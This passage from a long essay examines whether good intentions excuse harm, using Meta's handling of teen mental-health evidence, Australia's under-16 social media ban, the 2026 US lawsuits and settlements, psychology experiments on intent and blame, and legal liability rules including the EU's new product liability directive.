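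Inside Facebook, the mission could also be used to excuse harm. In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president, wrote in an internal memo that anything that connected more people was "de facto good", even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated on the company's tools. When the memo leaked two years later, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had never agreed with it. Zuckerberg said the company had never believed that the ends justify the means.

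### The laws that let platforms grow

In 1995 a New York court ruled that a brokerage firm could sue Prodigy, an early online service, over a user's post. Prodigy deleted offensive messages, so the court treated it like a newspaper that chooses what to print. Another court had already cleared a rival that did not screen posts, which meant a company was safer if it did not try to remove anything.

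Congress corrected this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it can remove offensive material without losing that protection. One of the law's stated aims was to promote the continued development of the internet. Congress was protecting a young industry for the good it might do. Facebook launched eight years later, in 2004.

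Section 230's protection does not depend on a company's good intentions. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied it to The Dirty, a website that invited users to send in gossip about private individuals. The court threw out a jury's award of $338,000 to a woman whom users had accused of sexual misconduct.

Without Section 230, a platform could hardly have let hundreds of millions of people publish posts it had not reviewed. Courts also dismissed many lawsuits under the law before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so outsiders learned little about what the companies knew.

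Another law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, set the age at which children could join by requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Edward Markey, who sponsored it in the House, later said that he had known 13 was too young but could not get a higher age through Congress. Most platforms barred younger children, who got in by typing a false date of birth. A site meant for the general public has to comply only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, which gives its operator a reason not to find out. The states that sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2023 alleged that it had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since early 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts.

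### How advertising rewards time spent

Meta earned about 98 percent of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. As a user scrolls, the platform automatically auctions the next space between posts to advertisers. Someone who stays for an hour instead of half an hour sees roughly twice as many advertisements. They also reveal more about their tastes, so the platform can target advertisements better and charge more for them.

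The platforms profit from keeping people scrolling. Their software picks posts partly by predicting which ones a user will watch or comment on. The feed has no end, the next video starts by itself, and notifications bring back people who have left. In 2023, Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated that six platforms had earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from American users under 18. They combined surveys with market estimates because the companies do not publish the figure.

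Zuckerberg has denied that the company puts profit ahead of safety, arguing that advertisers do not want their ads next to harmful or angry content. He can also point to the company's decision to show fewer viral videos, which he told investors in early 2018 had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

People spend some of that time against their own wishes. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users and estimated in 2022 that poor self-control accounts for 31 percent of social media use. When they gave participants a tool for limiting their own use of certain apps, participants cut that use by about 16 percent, although they did not have to set any limits.

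Another experiment helps explain why people stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. If other students stayed on, they wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if nearly everyone at their college left too, they would have paid an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram. Social media's billions of users are a weaker constituency than their number suggests, since many use it only because everyone else does.

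### What the companies knew

In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression", which it described as depression in teenagers who spend a great deal of time on social media. Other researchers pointed out that the evidence was thin. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that the founders had asked themselves how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible, and added, "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains."

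Meta itself studied Instagram's effects on teenagers. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of internal documents, and the *Wall Street Journal* began reporting on them in September 2021. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who had thought about suicide, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced the thoughts to Instagram.

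The company replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The survey had also asked about 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For each one, more of the girls who were struggling with it said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both sides relied on teenagers' opinions about what had caused their feelings, which are weak evidence of what Instagram did to them.

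A later disclosure concerned a better-designed study. In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran Project Mercury, in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less, according to a filing by school districts suing Meta that became public in November 2025. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the results. The filing quotes one employee who worried that this would look like tobacco companies keeping quiet about the harms of cigarettes.

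Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were relying on cherry-picked quotations. The complaint about the method has some merit, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But nearly every experiment of this kind has the same weakness, and academics publish theirs with a warning about it.

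The filing also alleges that Meta put off making teenagers' accounts private by default after its growth team predicted that Instagram would lose 1.5 million active teenage users a year. Meta made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021 and extended the protection in 2024.

News From The States quotes Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., as saying that Meta's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". That research, a set of opinion surveys and one short, abandoned experiment, is too weak to confirm this. It does show that Meta had serious reasons for concern and did not share them with parents.

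Facebook had far less control over research into its effects than Robert Kehoe had over lead research, because academics could recruit Facebook users and run their own experiments. But these disclosures may discourage companies from doing their own research, since a company that never looks for harm creates no documents about it for a plaintiff to find.

### How strong the evidence is

The most direct evidence on social media's effects comes from experiments that pay people to stop using it. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users who were willing to give it up for four weeks for $102, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so. Those who quit gained about an hour a day and knew less about the news. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

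Academics worked with Meta to run a much larger experiment, with about 35,000 people, before the 2020 election. Leaving the platform for six weeks instead of one improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users. All the participants in both experiments were adults, so neither measured the effect on children.

People in these experiments also left while their friends stayed. If social media does harm by changing how a whole school or college socializes, one person cannot escape that harm by logging off. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem by studying Facebook's spread from one American college to another between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook reached their college, compared with students at colleges that did not have it yet. The effect was 0.085 standard deviations, or about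 a fifth of the effect of losing a job. People used that early Facebook on computers rather than phones, and it had no endless video feed, so the effects of today's platforms could be better or worse.

Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024 and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames phones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness in his book *The Anxious Generation*. He and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that very short experiments pull down Ferguson's average, because people who quit for a few days may miss their phones. They found that the longer experiments mostly showed benefits from quitting.

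Surveys cover far more teenagers but make it hard to tell what causes what. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys of 355,358 adolescents in thousands of reasonable ways, so that no single choice of method could decide the result. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. Jean Twenge, Haidt and others replied that this figure combined boys with girls and social media with television. In a British survey of about 11,000 14-year-olds, girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media scored 50 percent higher for depressive symptoms than girls who spent one to three hours. For boys the difference was 35 percent. Some of these differences may arise because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones more.

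Haidt puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at 0.15 to 0.20, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. He points out that the correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is only about 0.11, even though lead is widely accepted to be harmful.

He is right that a small correlation can reflect a serious harm, but other evidence settled the case against lead. Researchers can measure lead in a child's blood or teeth, and have shown in animals how it damages the brain. Social media researchers mostly have to ask teenagers how many hours they spend online, which does not tell them what the teenagers saw. Some teenagers also use the platforms to find friends or help that they cannot find at home, whereas no child benefits from any dose of lead. Social media has clearly hurt some young people, but it remains uncertain whether it has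 made young people as a group less healthy.

Official reviews of this evidence have reached very different but compatible conclusions, and much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, asked whether anyone had shown social media to be safe. He warned in May 2023 that nobody could yet say it was sufficiently safe for children, and a year later he called for warning labels on it. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, which looked for proof of harm, concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

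### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The law applies to services whose sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is online social interaction. The aim that Facebook gave its investors in 2012 therefore helps bring it under the restriction. The government exempted services whose main purpose is messaging, gaming, education or health. It had also promised to exempt YouTube because of its value to schools, but reversed that decision in July 2025. The online safety regulator had found that children reported seeing harmful content on YouTube more often than on any other platform.

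Platforms removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts in about the first month, though some children had several accounts and others no longer used theirs. According to the regulator's survey, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026), more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the law took effect, and most children aged 10 to 15 were using it as often as before. Parents had also become less aware of what their children were doing. The regulator blamed the companies' poor age checks.

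The law had some effect on accounts. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with an account fell from 52 to 42 percent, with clear declines on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Children can still watch many videos without logging in, which may be why use fell less than account ownership. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports no significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

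A smaller study published in December 2026 found much the same. In July, researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, and 105 had kept or created at least one account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Only 60 said a platform had asked them to verify their age. The 136 teenagers spent about as much time on social media each day as a different group had in February 2024. Because the study included so few people and the surveys were more than two years apart, it could easily have missed a modest change.

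*Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the government has compared the law to a minimum drinking age. On that view, the law can change what parents allow and what children expect even if many teenagers break it. But a teenager who loses an account while their friends keep theirs is in the same position as the American students who wanted either everyone to leave social media or no one to. The law's supporters promised to free children from that pressure, but the platforms have not yet removed enough accounts to do so. The results so far are mostly about social media use, so they cannot show whether the law has improved anyone's mental health.

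Other governments acted before the Australian results were available. Denmark's main parties agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, with exceptions for some younger children whose parents consent. France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia announced limits of 16, and a Brazilian law that took effect in March 2026 requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's account.

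The warning lag, counted from the pediatricians' 2011 report, was ten years for Britain's children's code, which required privacy-protecting settings by default from September 2021, and 14 years for the Australian law. Both lags are shorter than those for DDT and for lasting national limits on leaded gasoline. Governments also acted before most specialists agreed that the harm was real, whereas with lead they mostly waited for agreement. One reason may be that age limits restrict people who cannot vote. In a late 2024 survey, 77 percent of Australians supported the ban, and nearly all of those surveyed would keep their own accounts under it.

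### Objections to age limits

The First Amendment makes it hard to impose age limits on social media in America, because it protects the right of children as well as adults to speak and to receive information. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors. California had relied on studies showing a correlation between the games and aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" when a state restricts speech. Lawmakers who want to keep teenagers off social media therefore face a heavy burden of proof, whatever the platforms' founders intended.

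In 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required a parent's consent, and blocked a similar one in Georgia. Other courts have been more willing to leave such laws in force during lawsuits. In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block Mississippi's law, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. In Australia, two teenagers and the discussion site Reddit each asked the High Court to overturn the under-16 law, arguing that it restricts political communication.

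The privacy objection is that a platform cannot identify its under-16s without checking adults too. It can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from what the user does online. Estimates from photographs are least useful near the limit, since a 15-year-old and a 17-year-old can look alike. Documents are more accurate but can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had accessed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which a contractor held to settle disputes about age. Australia's law forbids platforms from making government identification the only option and requires them to destroy information collected for age checks after using it.

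In 2024, more than 140 academics and child-welfare specialists called the Australian plan "too blunt an instrument". They argued it would cut off teenagers who find support online and do little to make the platforms safer. Design rules avoid some of these problems, because a platform can switch off autoplay for everyone without asking anyone's age.

### The 2026 trials

American plaintiffs had more success than legislators, mostly by attacking the platforms' design. To get around Section 230, they focused on features such as the endless feed and autoplay, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains. In the federal cases, Section 230 and the First Amendment still barred some claims but not others, according to AEI's *Federal multidistrict litigation and social media addiction*.

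The table gives the main results.

| Case | Result in 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million in damages, March | Both companies appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million penalty, March, and $567 million more, August | Meta said it would appeal the March verdict |
| Kentucky school district against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube | Settled before trial | More than 1,000 other districts still suing |
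| 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories against Meta | Settled for $12.1 to $17.1 billion, August | Judge approved the same day |
| Texas against Meta | Settled for more than $1 billion, August | Separate agreement |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court called KGM, said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, according to *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The judge refused a new trial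 in June.

A single verdict does not settle the scientific question, because a civil jury decides whether a claim about one plaintiff is more likely true than not, and social media could seriously harm some teenagers without changing the average much. The next Los Angeles plaintiff settled with the other companies but dropped the claim against Meta, without payment, days before jury selection. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*, thinks the two outcomes reflect how the parties are managing the cases more than the strength of the claims. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October.

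New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer-protection law, accusing the company of concealing what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children and harm to their mental health. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that the jury imposed the maximum fine of $5,000 per violation. The fine totaled $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

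The multistate trial began in Oakland on 18 August. Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens* reports that the states told the jury Meta had hidden what it knew, while Meta called its safety practices best in class. The two sides settled eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. It must also hide the number of likes from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that does not use their personal data to choose posts. The settlement also requires Meta to detect users' ages and give an independent auditor wide access.

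Spread over ten years, even the maximum payment is about 1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue per year, so the time limits may cost the company more than the payment. They could also send teenagers to its rivals. If other large platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and it pays $5 billion more, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta has nevertheless urged its rivals to adopt similar measures. American CFC makers likewise wanted their European competitors to face the same limits they did.

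Florida refused to join the states' settlement with Meta, calling it too weak. EPIC, a privacy group, wants further action on how platforms use personal data (*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) objects that the Kentucky school district's settlement with Google, which owns YouTube, entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm.

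### Whether good purpose was a defence

Meta's mission did not protect it in these cases. The company mainly disputed that its products had caused the harm and defended its safety work. The plaintiffs asked what the designers had built, what the company knew and what it had told parents, and they did not have to prove that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt children. In the consumer-protection cases, Meta's reassurances worked against it, because a company that promises safety can be liable if those promises mislead people. The states' settlement bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

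Section 230 protects platforms from much of the liability for what their users post, and Congress has been slow to add duties since passing it. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that affect minors. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

The same Congress moved much faster against TikTok. A bill to force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban became law in April 2024, seven weeks after its introduction. TikTok keeps people scrolling much as Instagram does, but members of Congress feared that the Chinese government would use it to spy on Americans or influence them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, ruling that the concern about data was reason enough. After the Trump administration repeatedly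 delayed enforcement, ByteDance handed control of the American business to a group of mostly American investors in January 2026.

A suspicion of hostile intent therefore seems to have produced a binding law more quickly than evidence of harm to children did. Other differences also helped the law pass. The government had been trying to force a sale since 2020, so the whole effort took longer than seven weeks. A sale would let 170 million American users keep the app, and it threatened no large American company. The Kids Online Safety Act, by contrast, would have applied to Meta and Google, and civil liberties groups opposed it because they thought it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

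## How people and the law judge well-meant harm

No two products in the historical cases differed only in what their makers intended. Psychologists can isolate intent by giving two groups of people the same story and changing only what the person in it meant to do. Most of these experiments concern a person who hurts someone, not a technology, and few ask whether participants would support a restriction. They can still show whether people take harm less seriously when nobody meant it.

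### Intended harm looks larger

In 2013 the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked 80 people to read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some participants read that he had made a mistake, and others read that he had lost the money on purpose so that his staff would work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants who read that the loss was deliberate rated the harm 39 percent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

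In another of their experiments, fifty-five people read about a water shortage, saw a list of its costs flash past, and estimated the total. The correct total was $2,862. Those who thought nobody had meant to cause the shortage estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people still overestimated when they could earn money for accuracy, and when they had a separate space to write down a punishment.

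The river experiment is less clear evidence about good intentions because accounts of its comparison group differ. Scientific American writes that this group read about an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* says the river had dried up for lack of rain. If the cause was lack of rain, the experiment compared harm by a malicious landowner with harm from a natural event, and did not test how people judge well-meant harm.

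In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, a study on a very different subject, about 330 Black and White Americans judged how harmful an act of cultural appropriation was. Average perceived harm was 2.32 when the person had good intentions, 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, and 2.99 in a control group. Bad intent raised perceived harm by about twice as much as good intent lowered it. If people judge technologies the same way, a weapon's hostile purpose hurts its reputation more than a product's good purpose helps.

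Legal training does not stop people from rating harm as more severe when someone intended it. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave stories about injuries and deaths to 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 people without legal training. All three groups rated the same harm as more severe when it was intended. The judges and lawyers rated intended harm much as the others did, but they rated accidental harm as less severe and wanted to punish it less. Baez and colleagues present this as expertise reducing bias. That is reasonable for punishment, but intent affected the experts' severity ratings more than it affected other people's. Regulators are not criminal judges, but if they judge harm in the same way, they may underrate the damage from a well-meant product.

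### Wanting harm and expecting it

A developer with benign intent does not want to hurt anyone but may know that the product will. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) tested wanting harm and expecting it as separate factors. In one story, Jenny is welding a sculpture with a partner. The versions varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she expected to, and whether the hand was burned. Across three experiments, 1,120 people each read eight such stories and rated the person in them. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained in the first two experiments.

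| Judgement | What the person expected | What the person wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame is deserved | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment is deserved | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Jenny's expectations mattered more than her desires in every row, though only slightly more for punishment. Cushman observes that someone who serves a guest a cake they believe is poisoned has done wrong, even if they wish the guest no harm. By this measure, a manufacturer's best defence is that it did not know of the danger, and a good aim gives limited protection to one that has read the toxicology reports.

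Another good defence is that something else caused the harm. In the third experiment, the partner sometimes escaped Jenny's hot metal but then picked up another hot piece and was burned. People blamed Jenny less in this version than when nobody was hurt, even if she had been trying to burn her partner. These results suggest that Meta was sensible to focus on disputing causation in its 2026 trials.

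People also judge harm less harshly when it is a side effect. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* describes two replications of an earlier experiment, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. Both groups judged an act more moral when it caused harm as a side effect than when it caused harm directly. The difference was moderate, just under half a standard deviation. Lead in exhaust and DDT in grebes were both side effects. But *Which Matters More*, which reviews studies of blame and praise, notes that people forgive unintended harm less readily when it is severe.

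Severe harm can even change what people think the person intended. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference", because people infer the state of mind from the outcome. In the best-known example, Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In both, a company chairman approves a new programme that will raise profits, saying he only wants the profit and does not care about the environment. He has been told that the programme will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. Of those who read the "harm" version, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 percent of those who read the "help" version said he did not help it intentionally.

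Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger gap, with 90.5 percent calling the harm intentional and 92.5 percent saying the help was not. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two other successes, one of them from a large international project. A Persian-language study from Iran, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, tested 16 stories on 416 students, 26 for each story, and did not find the pattern in any of them.

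The chairman was openly indifferent, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a chairman who hoped to cure a disease and regretted the pollution. It suggests that not meaning harm protects a firm much less once the public learns that the firm knew harm would result.

### Liking a technology

The experiments described so far told participants about a person's motives. Consumers and officials more often start from a general feeling about a product. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and that people who disliked it did the opposite. Actual risks and benefits, however, probably tend to rise together, because people do not tolerate things that are dangerous and useless.

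Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people use how they feel about something as a shortcut for judging its risks and benefits. They tested this by asking 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time to think. In that group the average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37, compared with −0.12 among students who could take their time. For pesticides the correlations were −0.47 and −0.07.

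In *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, Finucane and Alhakami describe a second experiment that gave people information meant to make nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives seem more or less attractive. Participants who learned that a technology had large benefits also judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment twice with larger samples, and the results mostly held up. Praising a technology's benefits still made it seem safer, which is the part of the theory that matters most for a useful product, but telling people its benefits were small did not make it seem riskier. Perceived risk also responded more strongly to manipulation than perceived benefit did.

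This supports the idea that an attractive purpose can make people less cautious, but mainly when they judge quickly. The students who took their time showed only a weak link, and the hearing on DDT lasted seven months. So the effect is more likely to matter before a hearing, when an official decides whether to investigate a new product at all.

A company's reputation for goodness can have a similar effect. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair reported that people rated a wine as tasting better when they learned that the winery gave to charity, unless they knew a lot about wine. John Peloza and colleagues found in the same year that people thought food from socially responsible companies was healthier and underestimated its calories. But George Newman and Daylian Cain found in 2014 that people think worse of someone who profits from a charitable act than of someone who profits from an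 ordinary business, even though only the charitable act does any good.

Studies of artificial intelligence suggest that good intentions may count for less when a machine causes the harm. César Hidalgo and colleagues asked several thousand Americans to judge the same accident or mistake, made by either a person or a machine. People judged the humans more by their intentions and the machines more by the results. But participants were rating the machine rather than the company behind it, so it is uncertain whether a developer's good intentions would have made their judgments less harsh.

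These findings bear only indirectly on regulation. Slovic's surveys in the 1980s showed that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, so lowering perceived risk should reduce the demand for limits. But those surveys found a correlation, and no one in the experiments above answered to constituents or risked being sued. A better experiment would vary the stated purpose of a harmful product, hold its usefulness constant, and ask people to vote on a ban.

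### Moral licensing

Good intentions might also make developers less careful. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the claim that a good deed, or a good opinion of oneself, makes it easier to behave badly later. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just been given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, and then to give to charity. Students who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $5.30 for those who used unflattering words.

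The second result has not held up well. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to replicate the work of Sachdeva's team three times, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and failed each time. In 2015 Blanken and two colleagues pooled 91 moral licensing studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Even that may be too high, because journals prefer to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is close to zero. A later analysis led by Amanda Rotella found a larger effect when other people were watching, so the effect may depend more on how people think others see them than on how they see themselves.

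Two studies are more directly relevant to companies. John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than a thousand online workers and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. The share who shirked was roughly a fifth higher among those workers. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong examined 49 large American firms and found that those with a better record of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly. That sample is small, and large firms under public scrutiny may well act both responsibly and irresponsibly more often.

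Nobody has followed a team of engineers to see whether a sense of mission makes them run fewer safety tests. Joy remembers passing over the dangers in a book about nanotechnology, which fits moral licensing but fits simple enthusiasm equally well. Moral licensing is too uncertain to rely on much when explaining why leaded gasoline or Instagram reached the market.

### One injury under four legal rules

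Courts have weighed intent for centuries, and how much it matters depends on which rule applies. Suppose a pest-control company releases poison gas in a restaurant basement to kill cockroaches, and the gas seeps into the shop next door and damages the shopkeeper's lungs. The company's aim was good. The table shows what happens under each rule if the company had also sealed the basement carefully.

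| Rule | What the court decides | Result for a careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Whether someone meant to hurt her, knew the gas would reach her, or ignored a serious risk | Usually no crime |
| Negligence | Whether the company took reasonable care | The company pays nothing |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whether the work is very dangerous even when done carefully, and whether it hurt her | The company pays |
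| Product liability | Whether the gas, its container or its warnings were defective | The manufacturer pays if there was a defect |

State of mind matters most in criminal law. *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law* explains that causing harm intentionally is a more serious crime than causing it recklessly, and carries a heavier sentence. But a good motive is rarely a defence. If the foreman knew the gas would reach the shopkeeper and released it anyway, he could not defend himself by saying he only wanted to kill cockroaches. Some health and safety offences do not depend on the defendant's state of mind at all. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had told subordinates to deal with the problem.

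In a negligence case, the court compares the company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose better seals cost $300 and would prevent a 1-in-100 chance of a $100,000 injury. The expected loss is $1,000, so a company that didn't buy the seals was negligent, but it would not have been if they had cost $5,000.

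A good purpose can affect what counts as reasonable. In an English case from 1954, a heavy jack slid across a lorry not equipped to carry it and injured a fireman on his way to rescue a trapped woman. The fireman lost his case, but Lord Justice Denning said he would have won if his employer had been a commercial business with no emergency to attend to. The court gave more weight to the value of the rescue, which any rescuer would have provided, than to the fire service's good motives.

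Under strict liability, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In 1948 the California Supreme Court applied it to a fumigator whose cyanide gas had escaped from a basement and overcome a pharmacy worker. The standard American summary of the rule, published in 1977, included the activity's value to the community among the factors for judges to consider. A 2010 revision dropped that factor but kept an exception for activities in common use, such as driving. A dangerous technology can therefore become exempt from strict liability by becoming common enough. This is a legal form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as its use spreads.

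All these rules generally require evidence that the defendant caused the injury. The shopkeeper can provide it because she fell ill within hours beside a basement full of gas, but a child who breathed exhaust from thousands of cars cannot show whose lead did the damage. *Regulation Works*, an online essay on the history of safety rules, points out that such harm fails the legal test of direct and proximate cause. The appeals court that upheld the American lead limits in 1976 avoided this problem because it was reviewing a regulation, not compensating an individual victim.

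### Defects that nobody could have known about

Product liability is strict in principle, but most legal systems make an exception for risks that could not have been known. Suppose the gas escapes as before, and twenty years later scientists discover that even tiny doses cause an unsuspected lung disease. Under the European Union's 1985 directive on product liability, the manufacturer could avoid liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that scientific knowledge when it sold the gas did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Most American courts reach a similar result by requiring companies to warn only about risks they could have known of.

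The defence is judged against the best knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by not reading the journals. The defence also fails once people know about the risk, even if they cannot prevent it. In 2001 an English court ordered compensation for patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For much of the period when these patients were infected, no test could identify an infected bag, but doctors knew that some bags carried the infection. The blood service was liable even though it was about as well-meaning as a supplier can be.

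Both of Midgley's inventions had a useful purpose, but the defence would have protected only the makers of CFCs. Nobody could have discovered the harm to ozone in 1930, whereas chemists had warned the makers of leaded gasoline before sales began.

The European Union has replaced the 1985 directive with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, including AI systems, whether on a device or supplied online. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Victims can claim for physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of personal data.

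The directive keeps the development-risk defence but makes it harder to use for software. A manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, or while the manufacturer still controlled it. A company that can send out updates usually keeps that control for years. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in the third year, the company cannot rely on what was known in the first. Member states may also exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. They can introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

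The burden of proof also shifts somewhat. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, which would still have been too short for many of the people harmed by lead.

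A company's purpose plays almost no part in product liability. A court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a medical app whose developers wanted to save lives has to meet the same standard as any other product. But liability only makes a company pay for harm. It does not stop the company from selling the product, so a firm that expects to earn more than it will pay in damages can carry on.

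### Approval before sale

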